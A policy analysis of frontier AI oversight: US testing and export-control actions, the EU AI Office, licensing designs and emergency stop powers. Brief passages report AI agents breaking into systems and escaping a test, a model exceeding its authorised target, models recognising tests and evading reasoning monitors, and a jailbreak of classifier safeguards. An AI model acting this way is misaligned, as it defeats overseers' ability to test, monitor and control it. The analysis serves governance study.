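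The system starts with a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how capable a model is at cyber operations. The agencies then choose a threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model. Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for developers to train models to pass them, and avoids showing attackers what the government worries about. But developers may not be able to check whether the tests measure the right thing. The threshold also depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the system, even though biosecurity is one of CAISI's main subjects.

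The director of the NSA decides which models count. He must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Pentagon. NIST is not on this list, so the government's specialists in measuring AI models, who have a say in how the benchmark works, have no named part in applying it. The order gives a developer that disagrees no way to appeal, and under its closing provisions it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

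Developers of covered models can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. News reports, including CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, often describe this as 30 days before release, but the public release may come later. If a developer planned to give banks and power companies early access on 1 June, the government could have the model from 2 May, while the public might wait until July. Anthropic had already done something similar in April, when it gave Mythos to selected partners first so that they could strengthen their defences.

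Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer three, and the order doesn't require it to wait for the government to finish. The May draft would have allowed 90 days, and BGR reports that some in the industry wanted 14. A 90-day review would have been a serious burden when new models arrive every few months, but the shorter limit leaves testers little time to notice something strange, investigate it and test again after the developer attempts a fix.

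The government and the developer also choose the trusted partners together. This is meant to help defenders repair their systems before attackers can use the same model. It also gives officials some influence over who gets a valuable product first, as the analysis on Mondaq points out.

Finally, the order states that nothing in its third section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause prevents officials from citing the order as the basis for a licensing scheme, but it doesn't stop Congress from creating one. Another provision preserves government departments' existing legal powers, so the government was able to use export-control law against Anthropic later the same month.

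That history makes it harder to say how voluntary the system is. The analysis on Mondaq suggests that participation may become close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refuses risks damage to its reputation and closer scrutiny on national security grounds. The Next Web goes further and calls the combination of secret tests, secret thresholds and early government access a de facto gate that companies cannot publicly challenge. A developer may legally release a covered model without showing it to anyone, so "gate" overstates what the order requires. But the word fairly describes the pressure on developers, who had just seen Anthropic switch off its models.

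### The framework that nobody outside has read

The agencies finished the detailed rules by their deadline at the start of August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not reveal what the rules contained, who had seen them or when companies would start using them. Officials went through the framework with industry staff the next day. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only participating companies would receive the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework on 10 September.

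Public knowledge of the framework comes mostly from the June order and anonymous sources. The framework probably sets the terms on which the government handles a company's model, including confidentiality, protection against theft and limits on which staff may see it. Nvidia staff attended the August meetings, where participants discussed models that anyone can download, but Axios' sources did not elaborate. It was unclear who would qualify as a trusted partner, or whether a foreign government could. Transformer reported that CAISI would play a "crucial" role, but no public document describes one.

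There are good reasons to keep the tests secret, but they do not apply to much of the other information about the reviews. The government could publish how long a typical review takes, how many models it has examined and what procedure a developer can follow if it disagrees, without helping an attacker. Without these facts, outsiders cannot judge whether the system is working, and companies new to the field cannot prepare for it.

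### The September accord and who checks it

After agents from several companies broke into other organisations' systems, the White House turned to a promise from the industry. On 29 September Trump signed a one-page accord with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers of control that it asks of each company:

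- controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release, and that keep it from hacking into systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor that checks them as well
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems

No government body appears in any of the layers. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Under it, each company polices itself, with an auditor's help, and the companies meet to agree on standards. Trump's description of the companies as "policing each other", reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord"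 on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026), is therefore not quite accurate. *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (NDTV Profit, 2026) notes that the text sets no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply.

Trump promised to name someone to oversee the agreement. Five days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing in the published material that gives the group a role in enforcing the agreement. In November the Associated Press reported that the administration had still not explained how it would monitor the companies. By then, officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some hoped this would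 bring the centre more attention and money, while others feared officials would soften its findings to suit the industry.

The companies met officials again in early December and accepted deadlines. They are to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to TNOnline's *EUA*, a Brazilian news report. By 31 January 2027 they are to agree on minimum standards for their controls, and their board committees should have met to assess compliance. They will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. For now the companies check themselves, using auditors they hire, who may start work before the minimum standards exist.

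The accord has some value because it publicly commits the heads of six rival companies to the same list, and a company that dropped its auditor would have to explain why. The text also says that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. But an outside auditor that depends on a company for its fee and its access is in a weak position to deliver bad news, and no official has a duty to act if it does.

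### How the two bodies compare

| | EU AI Office | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal basis** | The AI Act, which binds developers that sell in the EU | Decisions by the Commerce Department and agreements with companies |
| **Compulsion** | The Commission can demand documents and access to a model, and can fine a company that refuses | Companies choose whether to share a model |
| **Secrecy** | The law and the code of practice are public, but the Commission has not named the companies it questioned | It publishes few test results, and it works alongside a classified benchmark and an unpublished framework |
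| **After a bad test result** | The Commission can order a developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The centre can inform the developer and other officials |

The AI Office has far stronger formal powers, but CAISI can test models earlier. Its agreements let it test a model while the developer can still change it, whereas the AI Office may have to wait until the model is on sale in Europe. If CAISI found a danger in time, though, it would have to persuade the developer to delay the release, or persuade officials elsewhere in the government to use a law that Congress wrote for another purpose.

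## Reviewing a developer's risk assessment and issuing a licence

Neither the AI Office nor CAISI decides whether a developer may release a model, so neither offers a working example of a licence. OpenAI called for licensing powerful models in 2023, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, but the US government has since become more worried about overregulation. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out the fullest design, based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new types of aircraft. That design and Belfield's staged proposal are detailed enough to show how a model would move from first plans to public use.

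### Which models need a licence

Suppose a developer wants to train a new general-purpose model over four months, offer it as a chatbot and let other companies build products on it. In Salvador's scheme, the developer starts by telling the regulator how much computation it plans to use. The developer and regulator also discuss the design and timetable informally, so they can start working out how to test any unusual features. The model needs a licence if the training will take more than 10^26 operations. The regulator can also require a licence for a model just below that threshold if its design is new in some important way.

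A developer could lie about the figure, but Salvador considers this one of the easier problems, because few data centres can handle such a large training run. Belfield describes a check in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responds late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

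Keeping the threshold up to date is harder. Salvador cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that rate held from August 2024 to December 2026, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using roughly 9 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold. A regulator that never lowers its threshold will miss more and more dangerous models, but if it does, it will have to license a growing number of small developers. Salvador quotes a forecast that the cost of training a model with the same capabilities would fall from over $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028. The Institute for Law & AI calls this kind of failure, in which a legal proxy stops working as its drafters intended, "governance misspecification".

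The law could instead define covered models by what they can do. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines frontier AI this way, without a fixed computation threshold. A capability test is closer to what the regulator cares about, but nobody can apply it with confidence before training. It may also discourage developers from looking hard for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring extra duties.

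Spending is easier to verify because a company knows its budget in advance and accountants can check it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and come from only five to ten American companies. However, a spending test could cover a rich company's harmless models and miss a dangerous one that a small company built cheaply.

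Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* combines criteria based on computing power, computing cost, test performance, revenue and research spending, and exempts start-ups. How many models the law covers will depend heavily on whether a developer has to meet every criterion or just one, because requiring all of them will cover fewer models than any single criterion would. A sensible arrangement would use computation or spending to decide who must notify the regulator, and test results to decide how closely the regulator examines the model.

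### Permission to train

The model in the example is large enough to need a licence, so the developer applies for permission to start training. A board of government inspectors and independent machine-learning experts reviews the application, which covers the model's design and training data, the training timetable, the safety measures and the security of the data centres. The developer must also predict, with a margin of error, how well the model will perform at several points during training, and justify those predictions.

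The predictions determine how much protection the model needs. A developer that overestimates progress pays for security it doesn't need, while one that underestimates it risks having its work interrupted. The board can pause the work if the model already matches the best existing systems a third of the way through training and is still improving quickly. Salvador also wants the safety measures to cover somewhat stronger capabilities than the developer expects.

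The risk of theft is one of the main reasons to license training as well as release. Belfield would tighten security requirements over time, using a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. In 2024, he wrote, no company had reached level three, at which a developer could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, though state hackers are harder to stop.

### Testing and the decision

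While the developer trains the model, it and the regulator write a list of requirements and a plan for testing them. The FAA finishes this planning before its tests begin, but Salvador would do it during the months of training to save time.

His aviation examples show how precise such a list can be. From a height of 400 feet after take-off, a twin-engine aircraft must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2%. Its emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA adds special conditions when a design has unusual features, and the Airbus A380 had to meet 32 of them.

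Nobody has written a comparable list for frontier models. Salvador doesn't attempt one, and ranks the task among the most serious obstacles to his scheme. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly criticised a proposed federal framework for relying on test methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that did not yet exist. Putting these in place would take years. Salvador accepts that early licences would therefore have to rely more on general principles and the reviewers' judgement.

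Once training ends, the developer runs the tests, trying to bring out the model's worst behaviour with any technique that future users could apply. For each requirement, it submits the results and explains why they are sufficient. The regulator has full access to the model, including its weights. It repeats a secret sample of the developer's tests and adds private tests of its own. The developer submits evidence as soon as it is ready, so the regulator does not have to review it all at the end.

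Suppose the model passes most of the tests, but the regulator finds that customers could remove its safeguards by training it further. The developer can fix the model, which would mean repeating many of the tests, or ask for a narrower licence that doesn't let customers retrain it. Belfield would let the regulator require more tests or extra safeguards before release.

Some proposals make the decision more mechanical. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) scores each use of a system on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and record-keeping. The lowest score has to clear a threshold, so good records cannot make up for weak human control. But the paper defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm. Unless that scale is reversed, a more dangerous system would get a higher score and pass more easily.

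A regulator can also grant permission in stages. *Safety standards*, an online essay, suggests conditions that bar a developer from certain actions until it has met some requirement. For example, the developer might have to limit the number of users until the regulator accepts its safety argument, or keep the model from writing to the internet until outside specialists have tried to break its safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations first and to paying users within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). Under a licence, the gap between stages could depend on what the first users find.

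Developers need to know what they are being judged on. The advocacy group ARI (2026) complained in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". A company that doesn't know why it failed can't fix the problem or sensibly dispute the decision.

After release, the developer reports incidents and near misses, and retests the model with the regulator, using the latest techniques. Inspectors check that the developer still uses the safeguards it promised, and the regulator can suspend or revoke the licence. Salvador wouldn't require regular renewal, whereas Saparning would put an expiry date on every certificate. An expiry date seems better for frontier models, because new software around a model can make it more capable even if the model itself doesn't change.

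### What aircraft, drugs and reactors contribute

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) draws on three American licensing systems. It borrows two features from aircraft approval, a detailed list of requirements and a regulator that can ground a product. In January 2024, the FAA grounded Boeing 737-9 MAX aircraft until inspectors had checked them. But the 737 MAX also shows how approval can fail. Salvador recounts that Boeing persuaded the FAA to exempt the aircraft from one requirement and hid what it knew about unsafe systems.

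Drug approval adds a way to increase people's exposure to a new product gradually. A company runs laboratory studies and then several phases of clinical trials, and the FDA has to let it proceed at each phase. The history of drug approval also shows how much the length of the review period matters. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poison killed more than 100 Americans. Congress responded by requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe, but gave the FDA only 60 days to reject them. Congress extended the limit to 180 days in 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad.

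An AI law would also have to specify what happens if the regulator misses its deadline for a decision. If the regulator is short of staff, automatic approval would let models onto the market before it has read their risk assessments, while automatic refusal would keep safe models off the market.

An AI regulator could borrow nuclear power's separate permissions to build and to operate, which would correspond to training and release. Reactors must also have features that prevent accidents. For AI, Mark and Scher suggest isolating systems from outside networks and preventing models from getting out. These measures look especially useful after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test. Nuclear power is also a warning, because critics blame its approval process for holding back new reactors in the United States. Salvador notes that regulation may not be the whole explanation, since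 electricity generation had also stagnated.

All three analogies fail in the same way, because a developer may change a model every week after approval, while aircraft designs and drugs stay much the same. Requiring a full review of every change would discourage useful security fixes, but ignoring small changes would be risky because a little extra training can remove a model's safeguards. As a compromise, Salvador proposes that developers notify the regulator and repeat a sample of the tests while the model stays in use. This is reasonable for a minor fix, but a change that adds major capabilities should need approval first.

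Developers can also use a model internally before anyone has approved it, even on the day they finish training it. Salvador considers secret internal use one of the hardest problems for enforcement, particularly when a model could give its developer a large commercial advantage. He would protect whistleblowers, since employees are more likely than inspectors to notice it.

Some releases are also permanent. In 1937 the FDA sent out nearly all of its inspectors and chemists and recovered the remaining 234 gallons of the poisonous medicine, but they could not have recovered a model that thousands of people had downloaded. When a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the regulator should therefore test the model on the assumption that someone will remove its safeguards. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh likewise call for tests of dangerous capabilities before deployment when harm could be widespread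 and hard to reverse.

### When a review is worth its cost

A licensing system delays every covered model in order to stop a few, so it can do more harm than good. A review is worth its cost when:

**p·s·L > (1 − p)·f·B + D**

Here *p* is the chance that a model is unsafe, *s* is the share of unsafe models that the review catches, and *L* is the loss averted by catching one. *f* is the share of safe models that the regulator blocks, *B* is the loss from blocking a safe model, and *D* is the loss from the delay.

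Nobody knows the real values, so these numbers are invented. Suppose 2% of models are unsafe, the review catches 80% of them, and catching one averts a loss of $50 billion. Suppose also that the regulator blocks 10% of safe models, at a cost of $2 billion each, and that every day of delay costs $10 million. The table shows the expected value per model reviewed, in billions of dollars.

| Review | Loss averted | Cost of wrongful blocks | Cost of delay | Net benefit |
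|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 days | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 90 days, equally accurate | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.90 | −0.30 |
| 90 days, no mistakes | 1.00 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 30 days, catching only 40% of unsafe models | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

The total cost is about $0.5 billion for a 30-day review and $1.1 billion for a 90-day one. The review stops being worthwhile after about 60 days. With these numbers, a flawless 90-day review is worth less than an imperfect one that takes 30 days, the longest the US government's voluntary system allows.

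The regulator's work can take longer than 30 days, because *D* counts only the days when the developer would otherwise have been selling the model. A 90-day review that overlaps with training for 60 days delays sales no more than a 30-day review after training. This is a strong argument for Salvador's plan to prepare the tests while the developer is still training the model.

Even a worthwhile system may look bad in public. In the example, out of 1,000 models, the regulator would correctly block 16 unsafe ones and wrongly block 98 safe ones. Companies could point to about six mistakes for every success, while nobody would see the disasters the regulator prevented. The regulator could make fewer of these mistakes by asking for further tests before refusing a licence, but those tests would take time.

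The result depends heavily on *p* and *L*. If only one model in 1,000 is unsafe, the 30-day review averts an expected loss of $40 million and costs more than ten times as much. If 2% of models are unsafe, as before, but the loss from an unsafe model is $500 billion, even a year's delay is worthwhile. Much of the disagreement over licensing is about these two numbers, which nobody can measure well before a disaster.

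Given this uncertainty, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose in *Radical Optionality* that governments avoid overregulating in the short term and build up their ability to regulate if the need becomes clear. This would avoid delays that turn out to be unnecessary, but the evidence that regulation is needed may come from a disaster that a licence would have prevented. Their approach still shares some first steps with licensing, because a licensing body would need skilled testers and better test methods before it could do its job.

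The formula also leaves out the possibility that developers will test more carefully because they know a regulator will check, which is a benefit even if the regulator never blocks a model. It omits harm that a model causes while its developer uses it internally, which a licence for release does not address. It treats the review's accuracy as fixed, although testing is getting harder as models improve.

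### Tests that mislead

In the example, the 30-day review must catch about half of all unsafe models to be worthwhile. Evidence from 2026 gives reason to doubt that a regulator could do this with tests alone.

A licensing body would want to examine a model like GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the company's first to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws and develop attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections and released the model.

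After the Hugging Face break-in, the company had also written a new test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the released product, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

This is an improvement, but a score of zero can sound more reassuring than it is. A model with no failures in 300 independent runs could still have a true failure rate of about 1%, and even that calculation assumes the test resembles real use. Six days after release, an update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautioned that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". A test based on a past incident may also miss the next one. Salvador warns of regulators who assume that future harms will resemble past ones.

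Capability tests can overestimate or underestimate what a model can do. A model that refuses a dangerous task it could have completed looks less capable than it is. *GPT-6 Astra*, a review on the forum LessWrong of the model's system card, quotes OpenAI's solution, which is to count such refusals as successes. This gives a cautious upper limit, but the reviewer suspected that it also created some of the largest apparent jumps in ability. A regulator should ask for scores with and without this adjustment, because otherwise a model that has become more willing to refuse could look more dangerous.

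Models can also tell when they are being tested. The system card has a section on models reasoning about how they will be graded. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, showed more signs of recognising tests, according to its own system card, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, the regulator learns little about how it will behave in use.

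Car regulators had a similar problem with Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. For months Volkswagen gave regulators technical-sounding excuses, until an employee told them the truth in 2015. With AI, the developer may neither intend the deception nor know about it, so there may be no employee who can expose it.

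A regulator with access to the weights can retrain a copy of the model to refuse less often, then test what it can do. The regulator can also disguise tests as ordinary work, keep some tests secret and compare versions of the model from different stages of training. These methods should catch more unsafe models than reading the developer's results would, but they cannot rule out hidden abilities.

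### Making the developer prove its case

Supporters of safety cases would answer that the burden of proof lies with the developer. If the tests are too unreliable to show that a model is safe enough, the regulator should refuse the licence, which gives the developer a reason to invent better tests.

But stricter standards of proof also block more safe models. Suppose the regulator in the earlier example now catches 95% of unsafe models but blocks 40% of safe ones because their developers can't prove they are safe. For a 30-day review, the expected loss averted rises to $0.95 billion, but the cost rises to about $1.1 billion. The stricter standard makes sense only if the possible losses are larger, or if the developer can get a narrower licence instead of a refusal.

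A safety case also has to identify all the important ways a model could cause harm. Salvador thinks this is much harder for AI than for aircraft, since aircraft engineers have decades of accidents to learn from. Two safeguards that work separately may also fail together. If the developer overlooks a danger, the model can be unsafe even if every claim in its safety case is true.

Quantifying the argument doesn't solve this. Salvador describes a proposal to estimate the probability that each claim is true and combine the results. If a safety case depends on ten independent claims and each is 99.7% likely to be true, there is still about a 3% chance that at least one is false. A false claim doesn't necessarily lead to a disaster, but 3% is far higher than the one-in-ten-million annual risk in Buhl and colleagues' sketch.

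That sketch relied on the model being too weak to cause serious harm. OpenAI can hardly argue the same about GPT-6 Astra and cyberattacks, since it has placed the model at the Critical level. A safety case for such a model has to rest on its safeguards and on the security of its weights. The regulator can test the safeguards by attacking them, before and after release, and make the licence conditional on their continuing to work. If the developer publishes the weights, it loses control of the safeguards, and a safety case that rests on them no longer supports a licence.

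## Ordering a model off the market

A safety case that relies on safeguards can fail after the model is in use, so someone has to be able to withdraw the model. The export-control order of June 2026 forced such a withdrawal about a day after officials heard of a possible flaw.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they were the same underlying model with different protections. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity, while Fable 5 went to the public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitored Fable 5's conversations and blocked requests that looked like hacking. Anthropic had deliberately made the classifiers overcautious, so they also blocked many harmless requests.

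Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes what happened next, based on sources on both sides. On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its own researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details.

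The 90 minutes came from a phone call hours before the order existed, so they were not notice of the order. The letter giving the order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It took effect immediately, and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that "until further notice" it needed a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. The restriction covered people in allied countries, many foreign citizens living in the United States and some of Anthropic's staff. Americans could legally keep using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in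 real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed online.

On 26 June a second letter let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its foreign employees. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable remained restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

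Two things had visibly changed by then. Anthropic had worked with the government on a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often and passed them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic had also promised officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, faster warnings about serious flaws, and computing power for government research.

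It isn't clear which of these mattered. Lutnick's announcement mentioned only an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) could not establish what had persuaded officials. An official had told Axios on the first day that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own defences, which Anthropic could do little about. A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that a change of attitude at the company might be enough. A developer that received the same letter would not know whether to fix its model, wait for the government or change its attitude.

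### Whether the danger justified the order

The government mainly feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, a Trump adviser, gave the fullest public defence of the order, which he presented as a reluctant last resort. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports his claim that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused either to fix the flaw or to pull the model.

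That argument has some force. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. If Fable's safeguards had failed, attackers could have used those abilities while officials and the company argued. A government that waits for complete evidence in such a case may act too late.

But the flaw looks minor on the public evidence. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask. More than 100 security and technology executives complained that the order had taken the best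 models away from defenders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

Anthropic showed Moussouris the report and had an obvious interest in this conclusion. But anyone with the report can easily check the central claim by trying the same prompts on other models, and the government has published nothing that contradicts it. Anthropic also says that government testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

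Officials may have known more than they said. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company. If the report is true, restricting foreign access makes more sense as a response to it than to Amazon's findings, since a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal.

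### Whether export law allowed it

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, uses these letters to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence. BIS had used them before, for example to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Just Security notes that nobody had used one this broadly.

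The letter relied on two provisions. One lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains, lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The second provision is an odd basis for the restriction, which also covered users in Canada and Japan.

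The harder question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable receives only its answers, not its weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The government's best reply is that a rival could distill the model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. The essay answers that people can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from finished software, which the deemed-export rule expressly excludes.

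Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic and calls the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Some of a model's answers, such as working attack code, might count as controlled technology, which would be a stronger justification for blocking those answers than for blocking all access. He also notes that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

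No court has settled the question. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once the models returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes a November rule on remote access to chips and servers but does not mention access to models.

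### The order as a way of stopping a model

The June order led to a worldwide shutdown within about a day of Amazon's call and less than five hours after the letter. The EU's power to recall a model has not yet produced anything comparable.

The rest of the process was much weaker. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the order, and that no such review was required. S&P Global (2026) reported that he pointed to CAISI when members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis. An official told Axios that anything at Mythos level or above would have to go through the administration, but the government has not published a definition of "Mythos level". The letter explained how to apply for a licence, but Anthropic had no set way to dispute the finding.

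On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same capability, what would end the restriction and who would decide. The order itself should give a company most of those answers. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls this the worst version of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and came after release.

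The order also gave the government influence over companies that had not received one. DW reported that officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, and OpenAI agreed. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not use the voluntary testing system. This pressure may make developers more careful, but without a published standard it may also lead them to compete for officials' goodwill, and critics already suspected a political motive.

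### Emergency powers in other industries

Regulators in other industries also act before they have all the facts. US law gives them this power on quite different terms.

| Power | When the regulator can use it | Time limits | Route of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA clinical hold on a drug trial | For example, when participants face an unreasonable and significant risk | No overall limit. The FDA must explain the hold in writing within 30 days, and answer within 30 days once the company has responded to every problem | Within the FDA |
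| Emergency suspension of an aviation certificate by the FAA | When air safety requires immediate action | No fixed end, but a final ruling on an appeal must come within 60 days | A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board. The holder has 48 hours to dispute the emergency, and the board then has five days to rule |
| Suspension of trading in one stock by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | When the public interest and the protection of investors require it | Ten business days | A petition to the SEC, then the courts |
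| Automatic halt of the whole US stock market | When the S&P 500 index falls 7%, 13% or 20% in a day | 15 minutes for the first two levels, the rest of the day for the third | None |

The market halt is the fastest because nobody has to decide anything at the time. Exchanges set the trigger levels in advance, when, as Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, everyone is calm. A frontier model has no equivalent of a share index, but a few events could trigger a halt automatically, such as an agent reaching a network that its developer had blocked.

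A time limit on an order needs a rule on renewal, because otherwise the regulator can get around the limit by reissuing the order. In the 1970s the SEC suspended trading in one company's stock for more than a year by issuing consecutive ten-day orders. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that the SEC could not keep renewing a suspension on the same facts.

The FDA normally has to discuss a problem with the company before it imposes a hold, unless participants are in immediate danger. A hold can also be partial, for instance by stopping the highest dose while the rest of the trial continues.

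The FAA can also ground aircraft by issuing a safety directive for a whole type. The directive that grounded the 737-9 MAX applied only to planes with a particular door plug. Airlines knew from the start that an inspection would end the grounding, although the FAA did not approve the inspection method until 24 January 2024. A grounding can last much longer when the cause is harder to fix. The earlier 737 MAX grounding, after two crashes, lasted 20 months in the United States.

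### What a sound stop order would contain

Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) proposes a statutory agency that could conduct a 72-hour emergency review and then issue a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency justified it in writing within 30 days, after independent validation. This plan and the powers in the table suggest what a stop order for AI should contain.

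The law should name the official who may issue the order. In June, White House officials negotiated, Lutnick signed, and Kessler told Congress that the assessment took place elsewhere in the department. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an identifiable person to be responsible for each such decision. They also want someone to have used or tested the procedure for stopping a model. A regulator could rehearse with each developer by withdrawing a model from a small group of users and timing the withdrawal.

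The evidence required should grow with the length of the stop. For the first few days, it could be enough that government testers have reproduced the problem. Rasser argues that three days is long enough to judge a frontier model because the agency would be checking one specific claim against test results it already had. To keep the model offline for longer, the agency should have to show that the flaw gives attackers something they could not easily get elsewhere.

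Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have begun drafting a scale that could help with this. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily others could find the technique. The June jailbreak would apparently score low on the first criterion. But the companies drafting the scale would also be subject to it. Comparing models also has a weakness, because if five models share a dangerous ability, each developer can defend its own by pointing to the other four. The regulator should then restrict all five.

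The order should be as narrow as the danger allows. Rasser would respond to a narrow jailbreak with a patch and monitoring, and to a moderate risk with narrower access and more logging, reserving emergency orders for acute threats. Fable already passed suspicious requests to Opus 4.8, so officials could have told Anthropic to reroute anything resembling security work for a week and let Fable keep answering other requests. This would have failed if Amazon's technique also got past the wider filter, but testers could have found that out quickly.

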